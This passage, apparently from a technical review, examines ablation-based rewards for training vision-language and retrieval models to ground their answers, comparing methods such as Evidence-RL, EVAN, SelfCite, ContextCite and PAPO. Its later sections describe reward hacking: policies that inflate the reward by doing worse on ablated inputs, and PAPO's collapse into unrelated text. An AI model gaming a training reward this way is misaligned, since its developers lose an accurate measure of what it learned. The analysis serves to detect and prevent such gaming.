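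The noise row doesn't match the experiment. According to the paper's methods description, the noise is centered on zero and replaces the tokens, so it removes b too. The drop would then be J·e + J·b − J·ξ, which contains the same artifact as zero (J·b) and a random one (−J·ξ). This would explain why noise did worst on average, but not why it slightly beat zero at the first answer token.

The derivation also leaves out the controls. Suppose replacing any region with zero adds an artifact of 1.5 to the drop, and losing the evidence adds another 2.0. The evidence drop is then 3.5 and each control drop is 1.5, so subtracting them leaves 2.0. The subtraction cancels an artifact of any size if it is the same in every region, so only variation between regions does harm. That may be why the three replacements performed so similarly. The choice of replacement probably matters more for a trainer without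 controls.

A larger weakness is that the approximation holds only for small changes. Overwriting a whole object is a large change, and the model's response to it may not be close to linear.

### Evidence that remains in the neighboring tokens

The derivation assumes that the mean of the neighbors contains no evidence, which *Evidence-RL* doesn't test. It overwrites the tokens after the encoder's attention layers, and by then a token just outside the dog's box may already contain information about the dog. Averaging such tokens would put part of the evidence back, and the neighbors that aren't overwritten would also still contain some of it.

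If the mean contains a share α of the evidence, the part of the drop due to the evidence shrinks from J·e to (1 − α)J·e. With α = 0.4, a true effect of 2.0 would appear as 1.2.

Experiments by Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, suggest that the leakage is substantial. They asked models to list the objects in photographs, then overwrote one object's tokens with an average token computed from ImageNet. InternVL3.5, an 8-billion-parameter model, gave these results:

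| Tokens overwritten | Share of objects named correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 83.3% |
| Object, without its outermost layer of tokens | 81.9% |
| Whole object | 33.2% |
| Object and one surrounding layer | 23.7% |
| Object and two surrounding layers | 20.7% |

Overwriting similar numbers of random tokens left accuracy at about 83%, so the large drops are specific to the object. But the model still named a third of the objects when all of their tokens were overwritten. Guessing from the scene is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers used only photographs in which the models failed to name the object once an image generator had painted over it. Accuracy fell by another 9.5 points when they overwrote one more layer of surrounding tokens, which suggests that part of the remaining evidence was right next to the object.

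The second row shows that the object was almost as easy to name as before when only its outer layer of tokens was left. A box that is slightly too small could therefore miss most of the effect. An earlier study, *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), also used average tokens and concluded that an object's information is mainly in the tokens at its own location. The two results are compatible, since most of the information can be at the object's location while enough for an answer remains elsewhere.

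The problem may be worse for questions about position. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, asking whether one object was to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another. Overwriting the first object's tokens reduced the model's success at drawing a box around it from 84.5% to 19.6%. Accuracy on the position question fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%, while overwriting the same number of random tokens lowered it to 95.4%. Overwriting one more layer of tokens around the object lowered accuracy to 89.7%.

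One possible reason is that a patch of average tokens still marks where the object was, so the model can detect something to the left of the plate even with the cup removed. Accuracy can stay the same while the answer's probability falls, so the support drop might be larger than these figures suggest. Still, an ablation reward could easily give too little credit for looking at the cup. This matters for *Evidence-RL* because spatial questions make up 43% of its training set.

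Its method partly offsets this leakage by overwriting rectangular boxes, which usually include some of the surroundings, and by comparing the drop with controls instead of using its raw size. A trainer could reduce the leakage further by overwriting an extra layer or two and taking the mean from tokens farther away. The trainer could measure how much evidence remains by training a copy of the policy on the overwritten tokens, as with any other replacement.

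### Controls that land on plain background

Controls have a related weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. If a control box lands on clear sky, the tokens inside it are almost the same as those around it, so replacing them with their neighbors' mean changes very little. The drop will be near zero even if the policy reacts strongly to artifacts.

A dog differs from the grass around it, so overwriting the dog changes the tokens much more than overwriting a patch of grass does, even when the question isn't about the dog. Controls on sky or grass would then underestimate the artifact, and the margin would include the difference as if it were evidence. If all three controls fall on sky, their spread is also tiny, so even a small drop for the dog gives a margin near 1.

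If this were a serious problem, overwriting any object would produce a positive margin. *Evidence-RL* tested this by overwriting a random object box instead of the question's own. Across seven question types, the average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015, and the chosen region beat the controls in 48.7% of cases, down from 63.6%.

A comparison of average drops, using a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning, gives a similar picture:

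| Region overwritten | Average signal |
|---|---|
| Evidence box | 1.534 |
| Random region | 0.566 |
| Evidence box shifted to another position | 0.520 |
| Box of the wrong category | 0.319 |

Boxes of the wrong category had even less effect than random regions, so the background problem seems small on average. It could still distort the reward for individual pictures, such as a single bird against an empty sky, because an average near zero can include large margins in both directions. Since COCO has boxes for the other objects in a picture, a trainer could use some of them as controls and largely avoid the problem.

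The evidence box can also be too coarse. COCO has boxes for cars but not for wheels, so the evidence region for the toy-car question would be the whole car. The margin can then be just as large for a policy that recognizes the car and gives the usual number of wheels as for one that counts them, which is the same weakness a whole-image contrast has. Distinguishing the two policies would require a box around the wheels, with other parts of the car as controls.

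### Further checks on the signal

On 500 counting questions, overwriting the evidence box lowered the answer's log-probability by an average of 2.57, compared with 0.64 for the control regions. But the evidence drop was larger than the average control drop in only 63.4% of cases, so a minority of very large drops must account for much of the difference in averages. In the other 36.6% of cases, the gate would cut the reward for a correct answer by at least half, although GRPO would cancel this cut if it applied to every response in the group.

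The signal was weaker on questions about whether an object is present, where the evidence box won in 55.0% of cases. When the right answer is "no", there is nothing to box, because the evidence is the object's absence from the whole image. The final training set contains only attribute, spatial and counting questions. Counting questions, where the signal was stronger, make up 14% of it.

The researchers also repeated the test with blank images. The evidence box then won in 40.4% of counting cases and 44.8% of presence cases, and the difference in average drops almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the signal comes from the picture's content. The win rate expected by chance can be below 50% because the test compares one drop with the mean of three. If most drops are small and a few are large, a single drop will usually be below that mean. For an exponential distribution, which has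 this shape, the evidence box would win only 42% of the time by chance. The 63.4% on real pictures is more impressive against that baseline than against 50%.

Another test moved the box away from its original position. The measure of overlap was intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

| Box | Average margin | Share of cases in which it beat a random region |
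|---|---|---|
| Overlap of 0.7 or more | 0.501 | 73.2% |
| Overlap of 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.379 | 68.3% |
| Overlap of 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.341 | 68.3% |
| Overlap below 0.3 | 0.219 | 56.1% |
| Random region | 0.147 | 53.7% |

The trend is in the expected direction, but the test used only 41 questions, and the difference between 73.2% and 56.1% comes from seven of them. The original box had an average margin of 0.386, lower than that of the boxes that overlapped with it most, and shifting it by 20% of the image's shorter side raised the margin to 0.532. These reversals suggest how much of the variation is noise, though they also fit the possibility that object boxes are only a rough guide to the evidence.

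### Results on nine benchmarks

Training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-VL 7B's average over nine benchmarks from 61.2% to 67.1%. The published PAPO and VPPO models scored 63.8% and 63.5%, but they were trained on different data. Three other models gained 4.6, 1.3 and 11.3 points.

For the model with the largest gain, Qwen3.5 9B, the researchers also trained a version with the correctness score alone, on the same data and for the same number of steps:

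| Benchmark | Before training | Correctness only | With the evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench | 80.8% | 89.9% | 93.9% |
| SpatialEval | 52.7% | 40.5% | 54.4% |
| HallusionBench | 47.2% | 57.9% | 78.1% |
| VLMsAreBlind | 46.4% | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| FREAK | 10.0% | 18.7% | 23.1% |
| MathVista | 80.0% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| MMBench | 88.0% | 79.4% | 88.6% |
| MMMU | 66.2% | 36.0% | 75.7% |
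| ScienceQA | 90.8% | 82.2% | 93.6% |
| Average | 62.5% | 61.2% | 73.8% |

The evidence reward leads by 12.6 points on average, but the correctness-only run is a weak comparison. It made the model worse on five of the nine benchmarks, including a fall of 30 points on MMMU, a collection of college-level questions. If it had kept the original scores on those five, the lead would have been 5.2 points. (VPPO, retrained on the same data, also ended up below the original model, and a retrained PAPO fell into repetitive loops.)

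The results on FREAK are the most relevant to grounding because its images show things that contradict what people expect, such as eyeglasses with only one arm. Adding the evidence reward raised the FREAK score by 4.4 points over training on correctness alone. On VLMsAreBlind, nearly all of the improvement came from training on correctness. The original score on that benchmark matches the paper's score for Qwen2.5-VL 7B to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

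Three training runs with the evidence reward gave very similar scores, so its results seem repeatable. It is still unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right region. To find out, the researchers could have trained a policy with the same reward but random boxes in place of the evidence boxes, but they tested random boxes only as a check on the signal.

### When random regions train as well as real ones

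In *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) did run that kind of control, though for a different reward. They rewarded Molmo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, for directing its attention at the non-white parts of physics diagrams. Adding this to rewards for accuracy and format raised the average score on three benchmarks from 10.7% to 11.5%. When they replaced the map of non-white areas with random maps, the scores were between 11.4% and 12.1%.

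So the small gain, if it was real, didn't depend on which part of the diagram the reward favored. But when the researchers added noise to the model's attention before scoring it, performance fell to between 4.8% and 6.6%, so the reward did need to reflect the model's actual attention.

An ablation reward might behave differently, since it measures the effect on the answer. But the result shows why it isn't enough for a signal to distinguish good regions from random ones before training. The same doubt applies to *Faithful-MR1* (2026), which masks labeled regions to find the words in a response that depend on them, then rewards the policy for attending more to the image at those words.

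*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried a region-based ablation reward with no control regions. It replaced each pixel in the evidence box with an equal mix of its original value and uniform noise, then calculated the KL divergence between the policy's outputs for the original and altered images. The eight responses to each question then received bonuses from −0.10 to +0.10 according to their rank.

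Ranking, like GRPO's own averaging, cancels only the artifacts that all eight responses share. The method also sums the divergence over every token, which favors longer responses. The mix keeps half of the original signal, so a large number or a bright color may still be recognizable.

The researchers tested the policy on pairs of images with the same question but different answers. The policy got both answers right in 13.7% of pairs, compared with 12.2% after ordinary GRPO. It improved on questions about counts, attributes and positions, but its score on questions about visible rules fell from 15.4% to 14.4%. A rule such as the angle of a mirror may depend on several parts of a diagram, and a reward trained on object boxes doesn't cover that. With one training run per method, differences this small could be due to chance.

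### Using the ablated image to produce wrong answers

A trainer can also use ablation without rewarding the support drop. In *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present EVAN, a method that hides the evidence to see what the policy outputs without it, then trains the policy not to produce that output when the evidence is visible.

Before training, EVAN scores each question by how much the image helps with a correct response:

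(average log-probability given the image − average log-probability given a blank image) / −(average log-probability given a blank image).

This is the support drop per token divided by its largest possible value. For the toy car and a black image, it is 1.10/1.204, or 0.91. The trainer selects 20% of the questions, favoring high scores while keeping a mix of subjects. For each question, it calculates how strongly the score responds to small changes in each patch and blackens the most influential half of the patches, so no one has to label the evidence.

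During training, the policy answers these questions with both the original and the masked image. The trainer picks one wrong answer to the masked image at random and adds it to the update as a response to the *original* image, with a small negative advantage. The answer is added only if it is no longer than the longest normal response and, given the original image, more probable than the least probable normal response.

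In one of the paper's examples, the mask hides a train's arrival time at a station and most of its departure time. The policy generates made-up values for both and gives an answer of one hour for the length of the stop, although the timetable shows 15 minutes. Training then makes that answer less likely when the timetable is fully visible.

The policy is not rewarded for reacting to black patches, because the update uses only original images. The probability test also removes many responses that the patches themselves caused. In a sample of 100 responses that failed the test, 10 described the mask and 30 contained garbled text. Neither problem appeared in a sample of 300 responses that passed.

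Compared with DAPO alone, EVAN raised the average over nine benchmarks from 50.3% to 51.6% on a 3B model, from 56.5% to 57.9% on a 7B model and from 71.9% to 73.0% on an 8B model. The researchers then changed the image that produced the wrong answers for the 3B model:

| Image used to produce wrong answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 50.7% |
| Random half of the patches blackened | 50.8% |
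| Most influential 25% blackened | 51.1% |
| Most influential 50% blackened | 51.6% |
| Most influential 75% blackened | 51.4% |
| Completely black image | 50.9% |

Random patches and a black image were hardly better than no ablation, so most of the gain seems to come from hiding the right patches. PAPO did better with random patches than with salient ones, but it chose the salient ones without regard to the question, while EVAN's choice depends on both the question and the answer. The published confidence intervals, about 0.2 points either way, cover only the randomness in sampling answers from a finished model, not the variation between training runs.

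A more direct test used images altered to give a familiar object an unusual color or relative size. EVAN raised the 3B model's accuracy on this test from 81.6% to 85.0%, with almost all of the gain coming from questions about size.

The masks don't reliably mark the evidence. Some fall on blank background, which Liu, Chen and colleagues say is because vision transformers tend to store information about the whole image in such patches. The policy still answered 66.3% of the selected questions correctly after masking, down from 88.3%, so many answers were still visible or easy to guess. The trainer also calculates the masks only once, so they reflect what mattered to the policy before training.

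EVAN doesn't penalize habitual answers that are correct. If the mask hides the toy car's wheels and the policy still answers "4", the answer is correct and the trainer discards it. The policy can keep answering this way without counting. EVAN would penalize "4" only for a car with some other number of wheels, so it depends on training questions for which the usual answer is wrong.

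## Removing passages of text

A trainer can delete a sentence without putting anything in its place, which isn't possible with part of an image. What remains is still ordinary text, so deletion avoids many of the problems with black patches. Most of the relevant research concerns language models that answer questions using documents or notes supplied with the question, called the context. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds those documents.

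Deletion still changes more than the evidence. It shortens the text and moves everything after the gap forward, which alone can affect a model. Hase and colleagues found that shortening a text sometimes hurt accuracy more than hiding the same words from a model's attention. Deletion can also change what other sentences mean. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) give an example in which one sentence places John in Boston, the next places Charlie in New York, and a third adds, "He sometimes visits San Francisco." If the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "He" refers to John instead.

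A larger problem is that the deleted fact may still appear elsewhere in the documents or in the response itself. In another of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. Deleting his birth year from the context barely affects the second statement, because the first still contains the year. The same problem arises when a trainer scores only the final answer and leaves the reasoning in place.

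### Necessity and sufficiency

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use deletion to teach a model to cite its sources. The model answers a question about a long document and, after each statement, lists the numbers of the sentences that support it. If C is the context, E the cited sentences and r the statement, a citation gets two scores:

necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

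sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

Necessity is the support drop for the cited sentences. Sufficiency measures how well the statement's probability holds up when those sentences are the only context left. The reward is the sum of the two. The terms for the full context cancel, which leaves

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E).

The reward therefore compares two ablated inputs, one of which may be a few sentences long and the other hundreds.

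It also scores citations rather than answers, since the statement is the same for every candidate citation and only E changes. This can teach a model to report which sentences its statement depends on, but doesn't directly train it to depend on them.

The formula does little to discourage citing too much. If E is the whole context, sufficiency is zero and necessity is the drop from deleting everything. Extra sentences reduce the reward only if they distract the model. Chuang and colleagues therefore reject citations longer than 384 tokens, unless they contain only one sentence.

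### Results with a fixed scorer

Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to cite sentences. For each statement, the model sampled ten citations, scored them with its own probabilities and kept the best. They then trained the model on 2,000 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair made the same statements, but one had the original citations and the other had the better-scoring ones. They used SimPO, which trains a model to favor the preferred response in each pair.

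The model scored the citations before it trained on them, so the rewards stayed fixed while its weights changed. It couldn't raise a score during training by reacting differently to a shortened context. In a separate experiment with three rounds of training, the researchers built a new dataset after each round. Citations improved in every round, but mostly in the first.

GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement and whether they were all relevant. F1 combines the two judgments:

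| Method | F1 on five datasets | Average citation length |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 tokens |
| Best of ten citations | 77.5 | 93.4 tokens |
| SimPO training | 77.9 | 105.7 tokens |
| SimPO training, then best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 tokens |

The correctness of the answers barely changed (69.6 before SimPO training and 69.8 after), as one would expect from a reward for citations.

Both parts of the reward, necessity and sufficiency, helped on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Choosing among the ten citations by necessity alone raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6. Choosing by sufficiency alone raised it to 67.0, and choosing by the sum of the two raised it to 68.8. Always choosing the longest citation gave 65.1, so length explains only a small part of the gain.

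In training, the preferred citations were slightly longer on average than the rejected ones, so the model learned to cite more text rather than choose it better. Its citations grew to 152.9 tokens, and F1 on HotpotQA fell to 60.5, below where it started. Padding the rejected citations with random nearby sentences to match the preferred ones in length raised F1 to 71.5.

These scores measure whether the cited text supports a statement, not whether the model used the text. A sentence can support a statement the model could have produced from its training alone, so deleting the sentence may have no effect.

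### Two sentences with the same fact

Suppose a catalog contains the sentence "This toy car has six wheels" and, further down, "All six wheels are rubber." Suppose also that a policy, when asked how many wheels the car has, gives "6" a probability of 0.92 with both sentences in its input, 0.90 with either one alone, and 0.05 with neither, regardless of what other text is in the input.

| Sentences tested | Necessity | Sufficiency | Sum |
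|---|---|---|---|
| First wheel sentence | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Second wheel sentence | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Both wheel sentences | 2.91 | 0 | 2.91 |
| A sentence about the price | 0 | −2.91 | −2.91 |

Either wheel sentence can support the answer without the other, so each looks almost as irrelevant as the price when judged by necessity alone. An ablation reward that deleted one sentence at a time would score the answer as ungrounded, although the policy read it from the page. Sufficiency gives each wheel sentence credit for supporting the answer on its own.

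But sufficiency can't detect when the policy answers from memory. If the policy has memorized that this model has six wheels and gives "6" a probability of 0.90 whatever the input, every sentence appears sufficient, including the one about the price. The sum is then zero for every citation, the same value the table gives for citing one good sentence about the wheels. The sum helps compare citations for the same statement, but a single value doesn't show whether the answer is grounded.

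To reward answers, a trainer has to find all the sentences that state the fact, including paraphrases and sentences from which the policy could infer the answer, and delete them together.

### Many random deletions

ContextCite doesn't need to know in advance which sentences belong together. It makes many copies of the context, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half, and measures the probability p of the original response under each copy. It converts p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and fits a linear model:

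log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is 1 if the copy includes sentence i and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most small weights to zero, which makes sense because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while deleting one sentence at a time would take 98.

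Deleting one sentence measures what it adds to everything else in the context, while ContextCite measures what it adds on average when about half of the other sentences are missing too. In the catalog example, the log-odds of "6" are 2.44 with both wheel sentences, 2.20 with one and −2.94 with neither. Deleting one wheel sentence from the full catalog lowers the log-odds by only 0.25, but a linear fit over the four combinations gives each sentence a weight of 2.69 before LASSO shrinks it.

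When two sentences contain the same information, ContextCite identifies both, but its linear model wrongly predicts that losing just one would matter a lot. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to become unreliable when many sentences repeat the same information. If a fact appears in five sentences, random deletion removes all five only once in 32 tries on average, so a set of 32 deletions might not include any in which the evidence is gone.

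Across three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat the methods that Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared it with, including deleting one sentence at a time. Chuang and colleagues report a citation F1 of 79.1 for their own method and 68.9 for ContextCite with 256 deletions, but their model had already learned from labeled citations. When they started instead from a model trained on ContextCite's output, their method scored 71.5, which reduced its lead to 2.6 points.

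Using ContextCite inside a training loop would require at least 32 extra scoring passes per response in this setup, compared with one extra pass in PAPO. The same 32 or more passes can score every statement in the response.

### Rewards that take documents away

*CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies an ablation reward to the answers themselves. The training questions come with labels that identify the supporting documents. The trainer deletes one supporting document at a time, leaves the irrelevant ones in place, and measures the support drop for the policy's whole response. It keeps the largest drop, sets it to zero if it is below a threshold, and divides it by the square root of the response's length. The version with the best average performance for the 8-billion-parameter model rescales this score within each group of responses, then multiplies it by correctness.

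Deleting documents one at a time suits these questions because many require facts from several documents, and losing any one can break the chain of reasoning. If two documents stated the same fact, deleting either one would cause only a small drop. Keeping the largest drop also favors the deletion with the largest artifact, but averaging the drops instead made little difference in the reported tests (on one set of benchmarks, accuracy was 82.0% with the average and 82.1% with the largest drop).

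When Qwen3 8B reasoned before answering, it averaged 83.6% over seven benchmarks after training on correctness alone, 83.8% after training on the removal reward alone, and 85.0% after training on the product of the two. On PRGB, which is designed to stop models from answering from memory, the scores were 86.7%, 88.1% and 89.4% respectively. Tan and colleagues describe an advantage of more than 3 points on PRGB in every comparison, but their table doesn't support that. Without reasoning, the same model scored 76.6% after training on either reward alone.

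Their analysis of individual tokens also shows a possible artifact. Document numbers such as "2" score high, which they interpret as grounding. But deleting a document removes its number or gives it to another document, so a response that mentions "Doc 2" could become less likely regardless of the document's content. Replacing the document's text while keeping its label would avoid this.

*IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) rewards a search query by comparing the log-probability of the correct answer given the documents the query found with its average log-probability given documents found for other questions. The trainer also replaces the policy's summary of the documents, because the summary would otherwise preserve the facts. Only the words of the query receive the extra reward.

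They chose unrelated documents because an empty context differs from the original in length and layout as well as content. When they compared replacements in training, the empty context gave the worst results, mainly on questions that needed several facts. This is direct evidence that the choice of replacement affects a trained policy, though an empty result may also have signaled that the search failed.

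If the policy already knows the fact, finding the right document barely changes the answer's probability, so Liang and colleagues set differences smaller than 0.5 per token to zero. In the original toy-car example, lost evidence contributed 0.12, which this rule would set to zero. They also divide negative rewards by ten, because full penalties could teach the policy to stop searching. The method averaged 43.0% on seven benchmarks, 1.6 points above the best method that rewarded only whole responses.

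Three other methods reward a model for choosing what to keep in a memory:

- *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses a separate, frozen model to measure how much the collected evidence improves the prediction of the correct answer, compared with an empty memory. It divides the improvement by the largest possible one, as EVAN does for images.
- *InfoMem* (2026) compares the correct answer's log-probability with and without a candidate passage. In a test on artificial examples, this difference separated real evidence from similar but false passages more clearly than text similarity did.
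- *MemSifter* (2026) compares task scores with and without the chosen memories. Performance fell when its developers left out the comparison with no memories, which they attribute to rewards for easy tasks that the model could solve from its own knowledge.

| Method | What stands for missing evidence | What the trainer scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Context without the cited sentences | The model's own statement |
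| Tan and colleagues | Context without one supporting document | The policy's own response |
| Liang and colleagues | Documents from other questions | The correct answer |
| *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* | Empty memory | The correct answer |
| *InfoMem* | No candidate passage | The correct answer |
| *MemSifter* | No memories | Success on the task |

Scoring the correct answer shows whether the evidence is useful, but not whether the policy's own answer came from it. Scoring this way is reasonable for a reward that teaches searching or remembering, but a reward for grounded answers has to score what the policy wrote.

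### Nothing, an unrelated passage or a related one

None of these six methods uses a third replacement, a passage on the same subject that lacks the answer. The choice depends on what should count as missing evidence. An empty context tests whether the policy needed any document. An unrelated passage keeps the length and layout but changes the subject. A related passage keeps the subject too, so it tests whether the policy needed the particular fact.

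Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) show in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* how differently models can react to the last two. They used 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, they removed the supporting passage and the rest of its topic group, then supplied ten other passages. Four language models answered from those passages, and a fifth judged whether they had correctly declined to answer.

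| How the researchers chose the ten passages | Correct refusals |
|---|---|
| At random | 95.0% |
| GloVe, which uses word vectors | 90.0% |
| Contriever, which compares meanings | 76.8% |
| BM25, which matches words | 74.0% |
| Nomic, which compares meanings | 73.8% |

Each row covers 400 responses, so the small differences among the last three rows could be due to chance, but the gap between them and random passages is large. Franzone and colleagues conclude that models easily recognize passages on the wrong subject, but that relevant-looking passages lead them to give unsupported answers.

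These percentages measure refusals by the four answering models, not scores from the reward models that the study later trained. The study did not test an ablation reward. A high refusal rate doesn't make random passages the better replacement, because refusals inflate the drop even for remembered answers, as they do with black images.

Suppose two policies both give a wheel count of "6" a probability of 0.90 when shown the real catalog page. One reads the number from the page, while the other recognizes the brand and remembers the number. If the page is replaced with one about tax law, both decline to answer, and the probability of "6" falls to 0.05, a drop of 2.89 in natural log probability. If the replacement is instead another page about the same brand, without the wheel count, the policy that reads might give "6" a probability of 0.10, a drop of 2.20, and the one that remembers might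 give it 0.85, a drop of 0.06. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a related passage could be the better test of reading.

Related passages can interfere with an answer even when the evidence is still there. When Franzone and colleagues kept the supporting passage and added nine others, the share of fully correct and supported answers fell from 67.2% to 64.0% with random passages and to 57.5% with Nomic's. *UNREAL* (2026) likewise found that passages from a search interfered more than the same number of random ones, and that the gap grew with the number of passages. A related passage may also state a different answer, and the drop then measures the policy's response to a conflicting fact.

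A text version of a control region would help measure such effects. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (2026) hides the evidence in one test and, in another, hides other text of the same length at a similar position. A trainer could do the same with replacements, putting the related passage first in place of the evidence and then in place of an irrelevant passage of the same length.

Editing only the key fact leaves even more of the text unchanged. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, built pairs of contexts this way, one that answers the question and one that doesn't. Most of the 39 models they tested answered when the evidence was insufficient more often than they refused when it was sufficient. Qwen3.6 27B answered 28% of the time without enough evidence, and 57% when it reasoned first. Some of those answers were correct, which suggests the models remembered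 them. A small support drop on such a pair can therefore mean that the policy knew the answer or that it guessed the same answer from the remaining text.

Zhang and colleagues also used GRPO to train models to answer when the evidence was sufficient and decline when it wasn't. When the examples with sufficient evidence came from a different dataset than those without it, the models could learn to recognize the dataset instead of checking the evidence. A trainer who takes replacement passages from a different collection than the real documents risks teaching the same shortcut.

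## Keeping the policy from exploiting the ablated input

A policy trained on an ablation reward can learn to recognize the ablated input and respond to it differently, a shortcut much like recognizing a dataset.

A policy can increase the support drop by becoming more confident in its answer given the full input, or less confident given the ablated one. It can do the second without using the evidence any better. This is a problem once training rewards a larger drop, but not while the drop is only a diagnostic.

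### Doing worse on the ablated input

Suppose a policy gives "4" a probability of 0.8 with the photograph and 0.4 with a black frame. The drop in log-probability is log(0.8/0.4), or 0.69. If the policy learns to read the photograph perfectly, the probability with the photograph rises to 1 and the drop rises to 0.92, the most it can reach while the black-frame probability stays at 0.4. If the policy reads the photograph no better than before but lowers the black-frame probability to 0.004, the drop rises to 5.3.

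If the trainer differentiates the drop, the gradient with respect to the answer's logit is also larger on the ablated input than on the original. Raising that logit slightly, with the other logits fixed, raises the answer's log-probability by 1 − p times as much, where p is the answer's probability. That factor is 0.2 for the photograph and 0.6 for the black frame. It shrinks toward 0 on photographs as the policy improves on them, and grows toward 1 on black frames as the policy gets worse on those.

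Lowering the answer's probability on the ablated input is probably easier to learn than raising it on the full input. Raising it takes different skills for different questions, such as counting wheels, reading charts and measuring angles, but recognizing a black frame is enough to increase the drop between the two probabilities on every question in the training set. A correctness reward doesn't discourage this, because the trainer checks only the answers to full inputs.

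A policy may be right to decline a question about a black frame, but declining raises its reward whether or not it has become any better at reading real pictures.

*Evidence-RL* gives an example from the ScienceQA benchmark, where some questions come with a blank placeholder image. One asks whether a cement truck has a mass of 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The starting model answered correctly from common knowledge. After training with the evidence reward, the model replied that it couldn't determine the answer from the image, and the benchmark marked it wrong. The question doesn't need a picture, though the paper treats the model's reply as the intended behavior. On eight text-only benchmarks, the same kind of training lowered average accuracy by only 0.27 points, so the reluctance may be specific to blank images.

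### The direction of PAPO's ratio

The ratio r in PAPO's estimator, r − log r − 1, appears inverted in the paper by Wang and colleagues. In *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020) derives the estimator with the probability under the sampling distribution in the denominator, which for PAPO is the probability given the full image.

The difference is large when a policy does badly on the masked copy:

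| Score for one answer | Full 0.8, ablated 0.4 | Full 1.0, ablated 0.4 | Full 0.8, ablated 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support drop | 0.69 | 0.92 | 5.30 |
| Schulman's ratio | 0.19 | 0.32 | 4.30 |
| PAPO's printed ratio | 0.31 | 0.58 | 193.70 |

Once the masked probability is small, halving it adds about 0.69 to the score under Schulman's ratio but roughly doubles the score under the printed one. When masking makes a token less likely, the gradient of the score with respect to that token's masked log-probability never exceeds 1 in size under Schulman's ratio. Under the printed ratio its size is r − 1, which is 199 in the last column, so a few such tokens could dominate an update.

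A trainer who copies the printed formula could easily miss the mistake because the scores still look plausible. PyTorch's documentation for the same estimator warns that if the tokens come from the wrong distribution, the result is still nonnegative but no longer estimates either KL divergence.

The score is still unbounded after the ratio is corrected. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) considers a similar objective for text, which would reward a policy for staying distinguishable from one that takes shortcuts to memorized answers. It rejects maximizing the KL divergence directly because the estimate gets noisier as responses get longer, and because a policy can make the divergence arbitrarily large by favoring outputs that the other policy almost never produces. The paper uses a bounded substitute.

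That second problem creates another loophole in an ablation reward. The limit of 0.92 in the toy-car example applies only while the answer stays "4". A policy that can vary its response may find one that is very unlikely given the ablated input, without changing how it reacts to that input.

### How PAPO collapses

Wang and colleagues trained the 3B model with several values of γ, the weight on the KL term:

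| γ | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO alone) | 47.9% |
| 0.005 | 48.6% |
| 0.01 | 49.3% |
| 0.02 | 49.9% |
| 0.04 | 34.4% |

Accuracy improves steadily as the weight rises to 0.02 and then falls by more than 15 points, so a trainer who keeps raising the weight while results improve gets no warning before the drop. The safe range also depends on the model. At 0.02, the 7B model collapses without an entropy penalty, but the 3B model doesn't. If the trainer removes the penalty that keeps the policy close to its reference model, a weight of 0.02 can cause collapse even with entropy penalties.

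Masking the whole image also makes collapse happen sooner. This fits the toy-car arithmetic, because a completely black image is the easiest to recognize, though the larger KL term could also be the cause.

The collapsed 7B model wrote text unrelated to the question. GPT-4.1-mini rated how well the collapsed model's responses to geometry problems addressed the question, and the average was about 18% lower than for a GRPO model. The project page for *PAPO* shows one of these responses. The model mistakes a triangle's longest side for one of the shorter ones, gets √29 instead of √21, and then fills the answer box with repeated formatting code. The KL scores of the collapsed model's tokens also varied 8.4 times as much as the GRPO model's.

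Wang and colleagues identify several early signs:

- The training reward falls.
- More and more tokens exceed GRPO's upper limit on how far a probability should move in one update. In PAPO's objective this limit restrains the correctness term but not the KL term.
- Entropy rises for both the original and the masked image.
- The KL term falls sharply.

The last sign is odd, since a policy that exploits the KL term should make it larger. The plotted quantity may be a loss, which falls when the divergence grows. A trainer can avoid this ambiguity by recording the average log-probability of the responses separately under the full and ablated inputs. If it stays steady under the full input but keeps falling under the ablated one, the policy is probably exploiting the ablated input.

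The entropy measurements suggest that PAPO's collapse was more like a search for unlikely text than a case of the policy learning to do worse on masked images. Wang and colleagues calculate both entropies from the probabilities of the sampled tokens, so the rise means that the responses became less predictable under both the real and masked images. A policy that had only learned to recognize black squares would have kept writing normal responses to real pictures. The collapse is still good evidence that maximizing an unbounded gap is dangerous.

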